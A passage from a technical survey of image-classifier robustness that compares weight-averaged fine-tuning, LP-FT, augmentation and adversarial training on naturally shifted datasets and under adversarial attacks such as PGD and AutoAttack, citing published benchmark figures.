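If only the head changed during fine-tuning, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the two models' class scores. Suppose the zero-shot model gives a sketch of a lemon a score of 5 for "lemon" and 2 for "orange", while the fine-tuned model gives 2 and 3. The averages are 3.5 and 2.5, so the averaged model correctly chooses "lemon". This works when the model that is right is also more confident, with a wider margin between its scores. Wortsman and colleagues found that the zero-shot model tends to have the wider margin on shifted pictures,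 and the fine-tuned model on ordinary ImageNet pictures.

When all the layers have changed, that guarantee no longer holds. Averaging two networks that started from different random weights typically gives a network that does no better than guessing. But the zero-shot and fine-tuned networks share a starting point, and accuracy stays high along the straight line between their weights. Wortsman and colleagues connect this with earlier observations of networks that share part of their training, but they leave the exact reason open.

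For a large CLIP model, fine-tuning raised ImageNet accuracy from 76.6% to 86.2%, but average accuracy on five distribution shifts derived from ImageNet fell from 73.4% to 68.6%. The averaged model scored 86.8% on ImageNet and 76.9% on the shifts, better than the model before or after fine-tuning.

It also raises accuracy on CIFAR-10 and both reproductions:

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | Expected on CIFAR-10.1 | CIFAR-10.2 |
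|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | | 92.5% | | 88.8% |
| Fine-tuned | 98.6% | 95.9% | 96.0% | 91.3% |
| Weights averaged | 99.3% | 97.6% | 97.8% | 93.4% |

The gain of 1.7 points on CIFAR-10.1 is about what the gain on CIFAR-10 predicts, so averaging seems to have moved the model along the trend line. The expected values are extrapolations, since the best network used to establish the trend had 98.4% on CIFAR-10. But Andreassen and colleagues' separate fit on the logit scale gives similar predictions, 95.5% and 97.5%. The accuracy of 97.6% is still higher than any on CIFAR-10.1 in the 2018 and 2019 studies.

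Averaging does leave some effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Andreassen and colleagues' fit for that test set predicts 64.7% for the zero-shot model, 76.9% for the fine-tuned one and 77.7% for the average. The measured accuracies are 70.5%, 76.8% and 79.5%. The zero-shot model is 5.8 points above the line, fine-tuning removes this advantage, and averaging restores 1.8 points of it. CIFAR-10.1 may show no similar effect because the models' accuracies are so close to 100% that only a small advantage is possible, and because the sampling error with 2,000 pictures is about 0.7 points.

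Averaging also makes the choice of settings less risky. When a smaller CLIP model was fine-tuned with two different learning rates, ImageNet accuracy differed by only 0.3 points, but accuracy on the shifts differed by as much as 8 points. Validation on source images alone could not have shown which learning rate was better on the shifts. After averaging, a learning rate that had done badly on the shifts no longer required a trade-off between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on the shifts.

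WiSE-FT needs a model that can classify the images before fine-tuning, but a network like MoCo-v2 has no classification head. *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) therefore averages a linear-probed model with an LP-FT model. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) instead fine-tunes on masked images. It also tests the averaged model as a teacher for ordinary fine-tuning, which helps a good deal but does worse than the masked-image method, especially on OOD images.

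### A conflicting result from 2025

At least one later comparison favours full fine-tuning over frozen features. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) tested seven ways of adapting pretrained models, training on images from each of six domains in turn, including photographs, infographics and quick drawings. Full fine-tuning had the highest average OOD robustness, 73%, and linear probing, which keeps the pretrained features frozen, had the lowest, 61%. The other methods, which update different parts of the network, had similar robustness to one another.

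This is nearly the reverse of Kumar and colleagues' result on DomainNet, where models trained on sketches scored 79.7% on other kinds of image with linear probing and 55.5% with fine-tuning. Feature quality could explain the conflict. Kumar and colleagues chose CLIP for DomainNet because its pretraining data include both photographs and sketch-like pictures, and they warned that fine-tuning might do better there with features learned from ImageNet alone. Infographics and quick drawings are further from most pretraining data than photographs, and a frozen network can't learn new features.

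In the 2025 study, OOD robustness was also lower after training on photographs (64%), the domain closest to the pretraining data, than after training on infographics (73%) or quick drawings (72%). Training on an unfamiliar domain may add features the network lacked. The gap may also come from the test images, because each model is tested on the domains it wasn't trained on, and photographs may be easier to classify than quick drawings. Comparing every model on the same target domain would separate these explanations.

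## Whether gains on shifted images carry over to adversarial inputs

Cutout, LP-FT and weight averaging aim to keep accuracy high on photographs that were not chosen to fool a classifier. The evidence that they also help against adversarial inputs is weak. In one direct test, fine-tuned networks scored 94% to 96% on CIFAR-10 and almost 90% on its shifted test sets, but they classified fewer than 3% of images correctly when an attacker could change each pixel value by less than 1% of its range. Other methods have shown larger gains under attack, but most of the attacks were too weak for those gains to be good evidence of robustness.

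### Attack limits and robust accuracy

A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255, which programs usually divide by 255. The most common attack limit for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 per value, so an original value of 100 may become anything from 92 to 108. The change $\delta$ to the image must satisfy $\|\delta\|_\infty \le 8/255$, where $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the size of the largest change to any single value.

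Another common limit is on the length of the whole alteration, $\|\delta\|_2$, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For CIFAR-10 it is usually 0.5. Changing every value by 8/255 gives a length of 1.74, far above 0.5, but the length limit lets an attacker change a single value by half its full range, far more than 8/255. Neither limit is always stricter than the other, so results under different limits are not comparable.

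Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly in every version the limit allows:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\big]$$

Robust accuracy can't exceed ordinary accuracy, because the attacker is always allowed to leave an image unchanged. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, set up a public leaderboard for robust accuracy. They assume the attacker knows the whole model, including its weights, and they keep the allowed changes to each image small enough that the right label should stay the same.

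Computing robust accuracy exactly is infeasible for large networks, so researchers run an attack and measure the share of images the model still classifies correctly. This share is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because the attack may miss an alteration that would have fooled the model. A score near zero therefore shows that the model is not robust, even if the attack is weak, but a high score under a weak attack may overstate the model's robustness.

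### Why the attack has to be strong

The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at or near the original image and repeatedly changes the pixel values in the direction that raises the model's loss $L$:

$$x^{(k+1)} = P\Big(x^{(k)} + \eta\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_x L\big(f(x^{(k)}),y\big)\Big)$$

The step size is $\eta$, and $P$ moves any value past the limit back to it. The version with a limit per value uses the sign, so each value moves by the same amount at every step.

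PGD can fail to fool a network that is not robust. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, trace many failures to the fixed step size and to the usual classification loss, cross-entropy. The gradient of that loss shrinks as the network becomes more confident in the right class. If the right class scores 5 higher than the runner-up and all other classes score far lower, the gradient contains a factor of about $e^{-5}$, or 0.007. Multiplying all the scores by 40 leaves every prediction unchanged, but the factor becomes $e^{-200}$, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. PGD then has no gradient to follow, so the network looks robust.

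Croce and Hein's remedy is a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores:

$$\text{DLR} = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i\ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}}$$

Here $z_y$ is the score of the right class, and $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying all the scores by 40 multiplies both the top and bottom of the fraction by 40, so the loss stays the same. They also wrote a version of PGD that halves its step size when progress stalls and restarts from the best point found so far.

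Changing the loss lowered robust accuracy more than changing the step size did. Averaged over 43 networks trained to resist attacks, robust accuracy was 54.8% under a well-tuned PGD with cross-entropy and 54.0% under the self-adjusting version. Switching the self-adjusting version to the new loss reduced it to 48.5%.

AutoAttack combines this improved PGD, run with each of the two losses, with two other attacks. One searches for the smallest change to an image that alters the model's answer. The other, Square Attack, uses only the model's outputs and no gradients. Each attack runs only on the images on which the previous ones failed. When Croce and Hein retested over 50 published models with AutoAttack, robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported for all but two models, and more than 10% lower for 13 of them. They propose AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences,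 and it is still the standard one. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls it the most reliable evaluation to date.

### A random shift and an aimed shift

Robust accuracy, unlike OOD accuracy, is measured against an attacker who has full knowledge of the classifier and can alter each image differently. Miller and colleagues' Gaussian model lets us compute how much that knowledge helps the attacker.

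Take a linear classifier with weights $\theta$ and 95% ID accuracy on images with 3,072 values. Its probit value is 1.645. Now move the class centres by two standard deviations, $2\sigma$, in a direction $\Delta$ of length 1, and leave the spread unchanged. The new accuracy is

$$\Phi\!\left(1.645 + 2\,\frac{\theta^\top\Delta}{\|\theta\|}\right)$$

If $\Delta$ is random, the fraction has mean zero and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{3072} \approx 0.018$. A typical shift changes the probit value by 0.036, which moves accuracy to about 94.6% or 95.4%. Accuracy changes by less than half a percentage point in roughly four draws out of five.

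An attacker who knows $\theta$ picks $\Delta = -\theta/\|\theta\|$. The probit value falls by the full 2, to $-0.355$, and accuracy falls to 36%. The shift is the same length as before and is small compared with the natural variation among images, which lie about $55\sigma$ from their class centre on average.

The 36% figure depends on moving both classes towards the boundary, in opposite directions. An attacker who alters each image separately can do this by using the image's label to choose the alteration. If the attacker had to add the same alteration to every image, accuracy would fall to 36% on one class and rise to almost 100% on the other, for an average of 68%.

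In this simple setting, an attack still costs every classifier the same 2 units on the probit scale, so a classifier with better ordinary accuracy would also have better robust accuracy. That stops being true when images vary more in some directions than in others. If $\Sigma$ describes the variation and the attacker can move each image by a distance $r$, robust accuracy is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta^\top\mu - r\|\theta\|}{\sqrt{\theta^\top\Sigma\,\theta}}\right)$$

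Recall the two classifiers that reacted differently to Gaussian noise. Both have $\theta^\top\mu = 1.645$ and $\theta^\top\Sigma\,\theta = 1$, but one has $\|\theta\|^2 = 1$ and the other, which puts large weights on directions in which photographs barely vary, has $\|\theta\|^2 = 10$. With $r = 0.5$ and 3,072 dimensions, they compare as follows:

| Classifier | Ordinary accuracy | Typical change from a random shift | Accuracy under an aimed alteration |
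|---|---|---|---|
| $\lVert\theta\rVert^2 = 1$ | 95% | 0.1 points | 87.4% |
| $\lVert\theta\rVert^2 = 10$ | 95% | 0.3 points | 52.5% |

These classifiers are almost indistinguishable in a test on randomly shifted images, but their accuracies differ by 35 points under attack. Miller and colleagues note that real networks with similar in-distribution accuracy can also vary widely in robust accuracy, depending on how they were trained.

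### Non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that real networks rely on patterns like those used by the second classifier, and that these patterns are informative about the class. Adversarial inputs would then result from learning everything in the data that helps classification, rather than from learning accidents of the training set.

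They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it is positively correlated with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big] \ge \rho > 0$$

It is robustly useful if the correlation remains positive after the worst allowed alteration of every image:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

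Suppose a feature averages 0.3 on one class and −0.3 on the other, and an attacker can move it by 0.5. The feature helps classify ordinary images, but under attack its correlation with the label falls to −0.2, so it points to the wrong class. Ilyas and colleagues call such a feature useful but non-robust. Ordinary training doesn't filter out these features because it selects only for usefulness.

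To test whether such features exist in CIFAR-10, they built a training set that looks entirely mislabelled to a person. They altered each training image using 100 steps of PGD, with the change limited to a length of 0.5, so that an ordinary network assigned it to another class, and then labelled it with that class. An image of a dog with invisible changes might be labelled "cat". In one version the new class was random, and in the other it was always the one after the original class in the list.

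A new network trained on these images and labels should be useless on ordinary photographs if the alterations were meaningless. It was far from useless:

| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | |
| Altered and relabelled, random class | 63.3% | 55% |
| Altered and relabelled, next class | 43.7% | 44% |

Chance is 10%. The features an attacker can flip therefore carry information about the class even in new photographs that neither network trained on.

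In the "next class" version, every training image is labeled as the class after the one it visibly shows, so a network that learned from the visible content would label a new dog as the next class and score below 10%. The network gave the next class for only 16.2% of ordinary test images. When Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to make the alterations, the result was reversed. The new network gave the correct class for 5.8% of test images and the next class for 65.5%, so those alterations contained few non-robust features to learn from.

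Ilyas and colleagues point out that both scores on CIFAR-10.1 are higher than predicted by a straight line through the accuracies of ordinary networks. But Recht and colleagues fitted that line to much stronger networks, and when extended to such low accuracies, it predicts only 1% for the "next class" network. Using the usual drop of 0.45 on the probit scale gives more plausible predictions of 46% and 27%, still below the measured 55% and 44%. This is doubtful evidence of effective robustness, because even random guessing can lift a weak model above the curve. Both networks are also far less accurate than an ordinary network on either test set.

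In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features by rebuilding each training image so that it contained mainly what an adversarially trained network responds to. An ordinary network trained on the rebuilt images scored 85.4% on unaltered test images and 21.9% under attack at a length limit of 0.5. A network trained on the original images scored 95.3% and 0%. They also varied the attack's number of steps, step size and loss, but none of these changes lowered accuracy much further. *Understanding (Non-)Robust Feature Disentanglement* (2020) found that the gain extends to PGD with a limit on the change to each value, but not when that limit is as large as 8/255.

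### Objections to this account

Some adversarial inputs seem to involve no useful features. Ilyas and colleagues cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed alterations that fool one network but not others. Nakkiran found that a network trained on the altered images with new labels does not learn to classify ordinary images. These alterations look more like errors peculiar to one network than useful features. Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial inputs can have several causes, but claim that useful non-robust features are enough to keep a network vulnerable unless training discourages their use.

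Gabriel Goh raised a different problem with the random-class version. Altering an image towards "cat" may add faint visible cat features, so some of the 63.3% could come from robust features. Goh found that this effect can account for a small amount of accuracy. It can't explain the "next class" result, because the robust features there point towards the wrong class. The lower 44% on CIFAR-10.1 is therefore better evidence than the 55%.

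Goh also showed that the definition of a useful, non-robust feature is too broad. Let $r$ be a robust feature with a correlation of 0.5 with the label, and let $u$ be independent of both $r$ and the label but easy for an attacker to move by 2. The combination $(r+u)/\sqrt{2}$ has a correlation of 0.35 with the label, and an attacker who moves $u$ can reduce this to −1.06. The combination therefore meets the definition, even though all its information about the label comes from $r$. Ilyas and colleagues reply that such combinations would not produce their result, since a new network would learn nothing about ordinary images from changes to $u$. The reply is convincing, but it means that their experiments support a stronger claim than their definition expresses.

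The experiments also do not show how much of an ordinary network's 95% accuracy depends on non-robust features. A network reached 44% with these features alone, so they are informative, but a network that also has robust features available might use the non-robust ones heavily or only a little.

The CIFAR-10.1 result matters most for natural shifts. If non-robust features still help classify new photographs, a method can raise accuracy on those photographs by using such features better, which will not make the network harder to attack.

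### Fine-tuned networks under attack

A direct test has to score the same networks on both shifted photographs and adversarial inputs. Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan (2023) did this in *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias* for linear probing, fine-tuning and LP-FT, starting from a MoCo-v2 ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. They also tried to improve LP-FT by changing how its head is trained before fine-tuning.

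The researchers were concerned about simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to rely on the simplest feature that predicts the label. To measure it, they pasted a handwritten digit beside each CIFAR-10 picture, matching the digit to the class 99% of the time. They then tested on STL-10 pictures with random digits. Linear probing scored 78.6%, LP-FT 78.1% and fine-tuning only 36.3%, so the fine-tuned network had mostly learned to read the digit.

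The three modified versions of LP-FT are meant to prevent this. One uses virtual adversarial training, which penalises the head if small changes to the features alter its predictions. Another trains the head on features changed to maximise its uncertainty. The third averages several sparse heads, each able to use only some of the features.

The attack was ten steps of PGD with a perturbation limit printed as 2/225, presumably a typo for 2/255. This is a weak attack because the limit is about a quarter of the usual one. Each figure is an average over three runs, and the shifted accuracy is the mean of the accuracies on STL-10 and CIFAR-10.1.

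| Method | CIFAR-10 | Shifted photographs | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 91.4% | 81.9% | 0.03% |
| Fine-tuning | 95.4% | 87.5% | 2.31% |
| LP-FT | 94.4% | 86.8% | 0.18% |
| LP-FT, virtual adversarial training | 96.1% | 89.0% | 0.27% |
| LP-FT, uncertain features | 94.4% | 88.5% | 0.04% |
| LP-FT, averaged heads | 94.7% | 88.9% | 0.01% |

The modified versions beat plain LP-FT by about two points on shifted photographs, but none gets even 0.3% of attacked images right. The weakness of the attack doesn't matter, because a stronger attack or a larger limit could only lower these scores. The order of the methods under attack means little, since even the best, fine-tuning, fails on nearly 98% of the images.

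Virtual adversarial training fails because it protects the head against small changes in the features, while the attacker changes the pixels. A frozen feature extractor can turn a tiny change in the pixels into a much larger change in the features than the head was trained to withstand.

These runs may not show LP-FT at its best. Kumar and colleagues used it with the same kind of pretrained network and reached 97.5% on CIFAR-10 and an average of 92.1% on STL-10 and CIFAR-10.1. Trivedi and colleagues found that it had no advantage over fine-tuning when tested on the shifted photographs. A better-tuned LP-FT might perform differently on adversarial inputs, though its design gives no reason to expect that.

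On two other tasks, the same attack left more images correctly classified:

| Task | Method | Ordinary accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet, trained on sketches | Linear probing | 89.1% | 80.1% | 17.7% |
| | Fine-tuning | 76.1% | 45.2% | 41.6% |
| | LP-FT | 89.9% | 79.9% | 19.3% |
| Living-17 | Linear probing | 95.2% | 81.2% | 23.5% |
| | Fine-tuning | 95.2% | 71.7% | 15.6% |
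| | LP-FT | 96.4% | 82.6% | 21.4% |

On DomainNet, fine-tuning has by far the lowest accuracy on shifted images and by far the highest under attack. On Living-17, it has the lowest accuracy on both. Accuracy on shifted images therefore doesn't predict even which method will do best under attack. The weakness of the attack matters here, unlike on CIFAR-10, because the 41.6% for fine-tuning could reflect real robustness or misleading gradients that made PGD fail. Only a stronger attack, such as AutoAttack, could show which.

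### Robust accuracy during fine-tuning

Tests from 2025 and 2026 mostly measure shift on datasets other than CIFAR-10.1 and STL-10. The most informative, *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, tracked robust accuracy step by step while adapting a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a set of patches) pretrained on ImageNet-21k. It used a 15-step PGD attack with a limit of 1/255, an eighth of the usual limit.

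Robust accuracy first rose along with ordinary accuracy, then fell. On Caltech-256, a set of object photographs, several methods reached about 90% ordinary accuracy within 1,000 training steps, but their robust accuracy peaked at about 25% near step 400 and ended at about 10%. The pattern appeared with all seven ways of adapting the network. Accuracy on shifted images showed no such decline on DomainNet, where it closely tracked ordinary accuracy throughout.

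Someone choosing when to stop training therefore has to trade one goal against the other. Training past the peak in robust accuracy improves accuracy on ordinary images and tends to preserve or improve it on shifted ones, but it lowers robust accuracy. And because PGD gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, the true peak may be below 25%, even at this very small perturbation limit.

The paper's explanation is that fine-tuning makes a network rely on many weak, non-robust features. Its mathematical argument for this has a flaw. It considers $d$ weak features, each with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, and a pretrained classifier that gives each a weight of $1/d$. Fine-tuning adds another $1/d$ to $k$ of these weights. The paper concludes that 99% accuracy requires

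$$\eta \ge \frac{2.33}{\sqrt{k+d}}$$

so that updating all the weights ($k = d$) would allow the network to reach 99% with weaker features. But adding $1/d$ to every weight only doubles them all, which changes no prediction. The derivation treats the noise in the added terms as independent of the noise already there, although both come from the same features. The correct requirement for $k = d$ is $2.33/\sqrt{d}$, the same as before fine-tuning. The measured decline doesn't depend on this argument, but the argument doesn't explain it.

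Pretraining alone doesn't protect against adversarial inputs either. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) tested networks pretrained without labels by seven methods, and one network pretrained with labels. They scored between 91.0% and 94.7% on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, but none scored above 0.03% when attacked with one version of PGD.

The same study tested universal perturbations, which are single patterns that an attacker adds to every image. Several of them reduced the accuracy of all eight networks to roughly 10%, the level of random guessing. A universal perturbation produces one fixed new distribution, and accuracy on it is an ordinary average, as on CIFAR-10.1. Accuracy falls so far because the attacker chooses the pattern to do harm. Because the pattern can't depend on the label, it tends to push accuracy down to chance instead of to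 zero, much as adding the same alteration to both Gaussian classes ruins accuracy on only one of them.

### Augmentation under attack

AugMix and AugMax show how much results on shifted images and adversarial inputs can differ. When Wang and colleagues introduced AugMax, they tested their ResNeXt networks on CIFAR-10.1 and against an attack that moves and distorts the image instead of changing pixel values within a limit. The attack tries ten spatial transformations of each test image and keeps the one the network handles worst.

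| Training | CIFAR-10.1 | Worst of ten spatial transformations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.9% | 30.3% |
| AugMix | 88.9% | 54.3% |
| AugMax | 90.6% | 63.2% |

AugMix adds 24 points under this attack and nothing on CIFAR-10.1. Its training operations include spatial changes such as rotation, so the network was trained on images similar to the attacked ones. The gain against random distortions is real, but it is a poor measure of what a determined attacker could do. If a network misclassifies an image under 5% of the possible transformations, ten random tries will miss all of those 60% of the time ($0.95^{10} \approx 0.6$), and the image will count as correctly classified. The result also doesn't measure robustness to small changes to pixel values, which are the usual threat.

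*A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) tested networks with PGD, using separate limits on the change to each pixel value and on the total length of the change. It compared ordinary training with augmentation methods including AugMix, RandAugment and PixMix. These three beat ordinary training in overall robustness across corruptions, attacks and changes of image style combined. The paper attributes this to the methods sometimes producing images very close to the original, which trains the network to give stable answers when an image changes slightly.

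This could help somewhat, but the Gaussian example suggests why the benefit would be small. In 3,072 dimensions, a random small change almost never resembles the one an attacker would choose, so a network can be stable under nearly all small changes and still fail under the worst one. A ranking that combines results on corruptions and attacks can also obscure a small gain under attack when the gain on corruptions is large. AugMix cut the error on CIFAR-10-C from 30.5% to 15.2% in this study. Before crediting augmentation with robustness to attacks, one would want to see how much it improves on ordinary training under AutoAttack.

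### Attacks on networks that adapt at test time

Test-time adaptation is harder to evaluate because the network changes as it processes the test images. Croce and colleagues' standard evaluation excludes models that run an optimisation at test time. Computing gradients through that optimisation is difficult or takes a great deal of compute, so a standard attack may fail even when the model isn't robust. A fair test requires an attack designed for the particular method.

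With that caution, Tent's available results are poor. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) attacked every test image in four domains: art, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photographs. Average accuracy across the four was 7.3% for ordinary training without adaptation and 9.5% for Tent. Tent gained about three points on clip art and six on product pictures, but did slightly worse than no adaptation on the other two. A baseline trained for robustness averaged 37.9% without adaptation.

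The same paper's method, SAFER, raised Tent's average to 33.7%, still below that baseline. On art images from another collection, Tent with SAFER scored about 73% on a "transfer set" of images attacked with AutoAttack at 8/255. The images in a transfer set are computed against one model and then given to others, so this is a weaker test than running AutoAttack on the adapted network itself. The 73% shows resistance to attacks made for a different model and could be much higher than the network's robust accuracy.

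Adaptation may also create a new weakness, because a network's output for one image can depend on the other images it has processed. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) develops attacks on five methods that, like Tent, adjust normalisation layers, and tests the attacks on CIFAR-10-C and similar sets of corrupted images.

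## Adversarial training on shifted images

Adversarial training is the standard way to make a network resist attacks. It trains the network on images altered to raise its loss. A network trained this way on CIFAR-10 can classify 50% to 70% of images correctly under attacks that reduce an ordinary network's accuracy to almost zero.

Adversarial training usually lowers ordinary accuracy, and it doesn't seem to improve accuracy on new photographs beyond what a network's ordinary accuracy predicts. Adversarially trained networks keep some of their resistance to attacks when the distribution changes. One of the best networks of 2023 had a robust accuracy of 71% on CIFAR-10 and 44% on a mixture of shifted photographs and corrupted images.

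### Training on the worst case

Where ordinary training minimises the average loss, adversarial training minimises the average of the highest loss that an attacker could cause on each training image:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

For each batch of images, PGD searches over several steps for the alterations $\delta_i$ that raise the loss most. Gradient descent then changes the weights $\theta$ to lower the loss on the altered images. Each PGD step requires another gradient computation, so training with eight steps takes about nine times as long as ordinary training.

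A variant called TRADES keeps the original image in the loss and penalises any change in the prediction:

$$\ell\big(f(x),y\big)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell\big(f(x),f(x+\delta)\big)$$

The second term resembles the virtual adversarial loss in VADA because both compare two predictions and need no label. A larger $\beta$ puts more weight on stable predictions relative to correct ones.

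Adversarial training can greatly reduce ordinary accuracy. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that a ResNet-18 trained against PGD had 83.4% ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 49.4% robust accuracy at the usual limit of 8/255. An ordinary ResNet-18 reaches about 95% ordinary accuracy. Larger networks and more data reduce this loss, but Croce and colleagues noted in 2021 that every highly robust network on their leaderboard was still clearly less accurate than ordinary ones. The leader at the time had 92.2% ordinary and 66.6% robust accuracy.

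A small example shows why adversarial training can lower accuracy. Suppose an image consists of two numbers and there are two classes, $y = 1$ and $y = -1$. The first number averages $1.5y$ with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages $0.2y$ with a standard deviation of 0.1, so it is small but very reliable. The best ordinary classifier weights each number by its mean divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1.5 and 20. An attacker who can change each number by 0.5 can easily reverse the sign of the second, so the best defence is to ignore it.

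| Classifier | Ordinary accuracy | Under attack | After a shift that cuts the second mean to 0.05 | After a shift that cuts the first mean to 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses both numbers | 99.4% | 3.6% | 90.3% | 98.6% |
| Uses only the first | 93.3% | 84.1% | 93.3% | 84.1% |

Adversarial training can raise or lower accuracy on shifted images, depending on which features the shift damages. It helps if the shift mostly weakens the non-robust features that the training discards. The shift from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1 doesn't seem to do this, since a network that Ilyas and colleagues trained so that it could learn only from non-robust features was about as accurate on CIFAR-10.1 as on CIFAR-10.

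### Ordinary accuracy on shifted photographs

Croce and colleagues measured the ordinary accuracy of robust networks on CIFAR-10.1, CINIC-10 and CIFAR-10-C. Networks with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to be more accurate on all three. But Croce and colleagues point out that higher robust accuracy often comes with higher ordinary accuracy, which by itself predicts better results on shifted images.

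The results for 20 robust networks in *OODRobustBench* allow a rough separation of the two. Li and colleagues report each network's accuracy on shifted images as an average, with half the weight on photographs and pictures from other sources and half on computed corruptions. The first half consists of CIFAR-10.1, CIFAR-10.2, the ImageNet part of CINIC-10, and CIFAR-10-R, a set of shrunken paintings, toys and other renditions from ImageNet-R. A simple formula fits the results:

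$$\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}} \approx 1.1\cdot\text{acc}_{\text{orig}} - 26.8\%$$

All 20 networks are within about 1.1 points of this prediction, although their robust accuracies range from 43% to 71%. Three pairs with similar ordinary accuracy show how little robust accuracy adds:

| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy | Ordinary accuracy on shifted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MART | 87.5% | 56.7% | 70.2% |
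| PORT | 87.2% | 62.7% | 69.2% |
| RST | 89.6% | 59.8% | 71.5% |
| DDPM | 88.7% | 66.2% | 70.6% |
| DyART | 93.6% | 64.7% | 77.2% |
| BDM | 93.2% | 70.7% | 76.0% |

In each pair, the second network is about six points more robust but about one point less accurate on shifted images. In some other pairs, the more robust network is more accurate on shifted images by a similar amount, so there is no sign that robustness reduces this accuracy either.

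These comparisons are all between robust networks, so they would not show a benefit or cost common to all of them. A direct test would compare a robust network with an ordinary one of equal CIFAR-10 accuracy. An ordinary network with 88% accuracy on CIFAR-10 should score about 76.6% on CIFAR-10.1, given the usual loss of 0.45 on the probit scale. A robust network with 88% on CIFAR-10 would have to exceed that score by nearly two points for the difference to stand out from the sampling error of 2,000 images.

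Evidence from other datasets makes a large benefit unlikely. Taori and colleagues' ImageNet study included adversarially trained networks, and most of the robustness techniques they tested gave no effective robustness on unaltered photographs. *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (2022) found that error on adversarial images is strongly correlated with error on natural shifts, but adds no significant information for predicting it once ordinary in-distribution error is taken into account.

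Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, compared ordinary and adversarial training. They started with a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, trained it on several domains at once, and tested it on a domain it had not seen. For adversarial training, they gave equal weight to clean images and images altered by five PGD steps with a perturbation limit of 2/255.

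PACS contains photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. OfficeHome contains office and household objects in four styles, VLCS combines four collections of photographs, and TerraIncognita contains wildlife pictures from camera traps. The last row covers Camelyon17, the tumour-detection task whose test slides come from a new hospital. The final two columns show how much adversarial training lowers accuracy, measured on the probit scale.

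| Dataset | Training domains: ordinary → adversarial training | Unseen domain: ordinary → adversarial training | Probit cost, training domains | Probit cost, unseen domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 94.7 → 92.8% | 80.2 → 75.3% | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| OfficeHome | 77.1 → 72.0% | 58.9 → 52.2% | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| VLCS | 84.3 → 79.7% | 74.6 → 69.2% | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| TerraIncognita | 86.7 → 71.6% | 44.1 → 27.5% | 0.54 | 0.45 |
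| Camelyon17 | 97.5 → 95.3% | 93.6 → 91.4% | 0.28 | 0.15 |

Adversarial training lowered accuracy on the unseen domain in every case. TRADES, which made the networks more robust, usually lowered it further. Alhamoud and colleagues conclude that robust networks generalise worse. This holds for raw accuracy, but on the first three datasets, probit-transformed accuracy fell by about the same amount on the seen and unseen domains. If the linear trend has a slope near 1 there, adversarial training moved the networks down along that trend. On wildlife and hospital images, probit-transformed accuracy fell less on the unseen domain, which could be a little effective robustness, though accuracy on those domains also varied by one to three points between training runs.

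These results appear to contradict earlier findings that adversarially trained features transfer well to new tasks. Alhamoud and colleagues explain that those studies fine-tuned the network on labelled images from the new task, whereas their own networks never trained on target images. Features can be a good starting point for further training even if they don't improve accuracy on images from a new source without it.

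### A theory that predicts a benefit

Yi, Hou and colleagues (2021), in *Improved OOD Generalization via Adversarial Training and Pre-training*, argue that resistance to small image alterations should help on new distributions. If every image from the new distribution can be paired with one from the old that differs by at most $r$ in any pixel value, each new image amounts to a slightly altered old one. A network whose loss changes little under such alterations should then do almost as well on the new distribution.

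Their theorem makes this precise. Let $\epsilon$ be the average amount by which the loss can change when an attacker alters the training images by up to $2r$. With probability at least $1-q$, the difference between the loss on any distribution within distance $r$ and the loss on the training set is at most

$$\epsilon + M\sqrt{\frac{(2d)^{2B/r^2+1}\log 2+2\log(1/q)}{n}}$$

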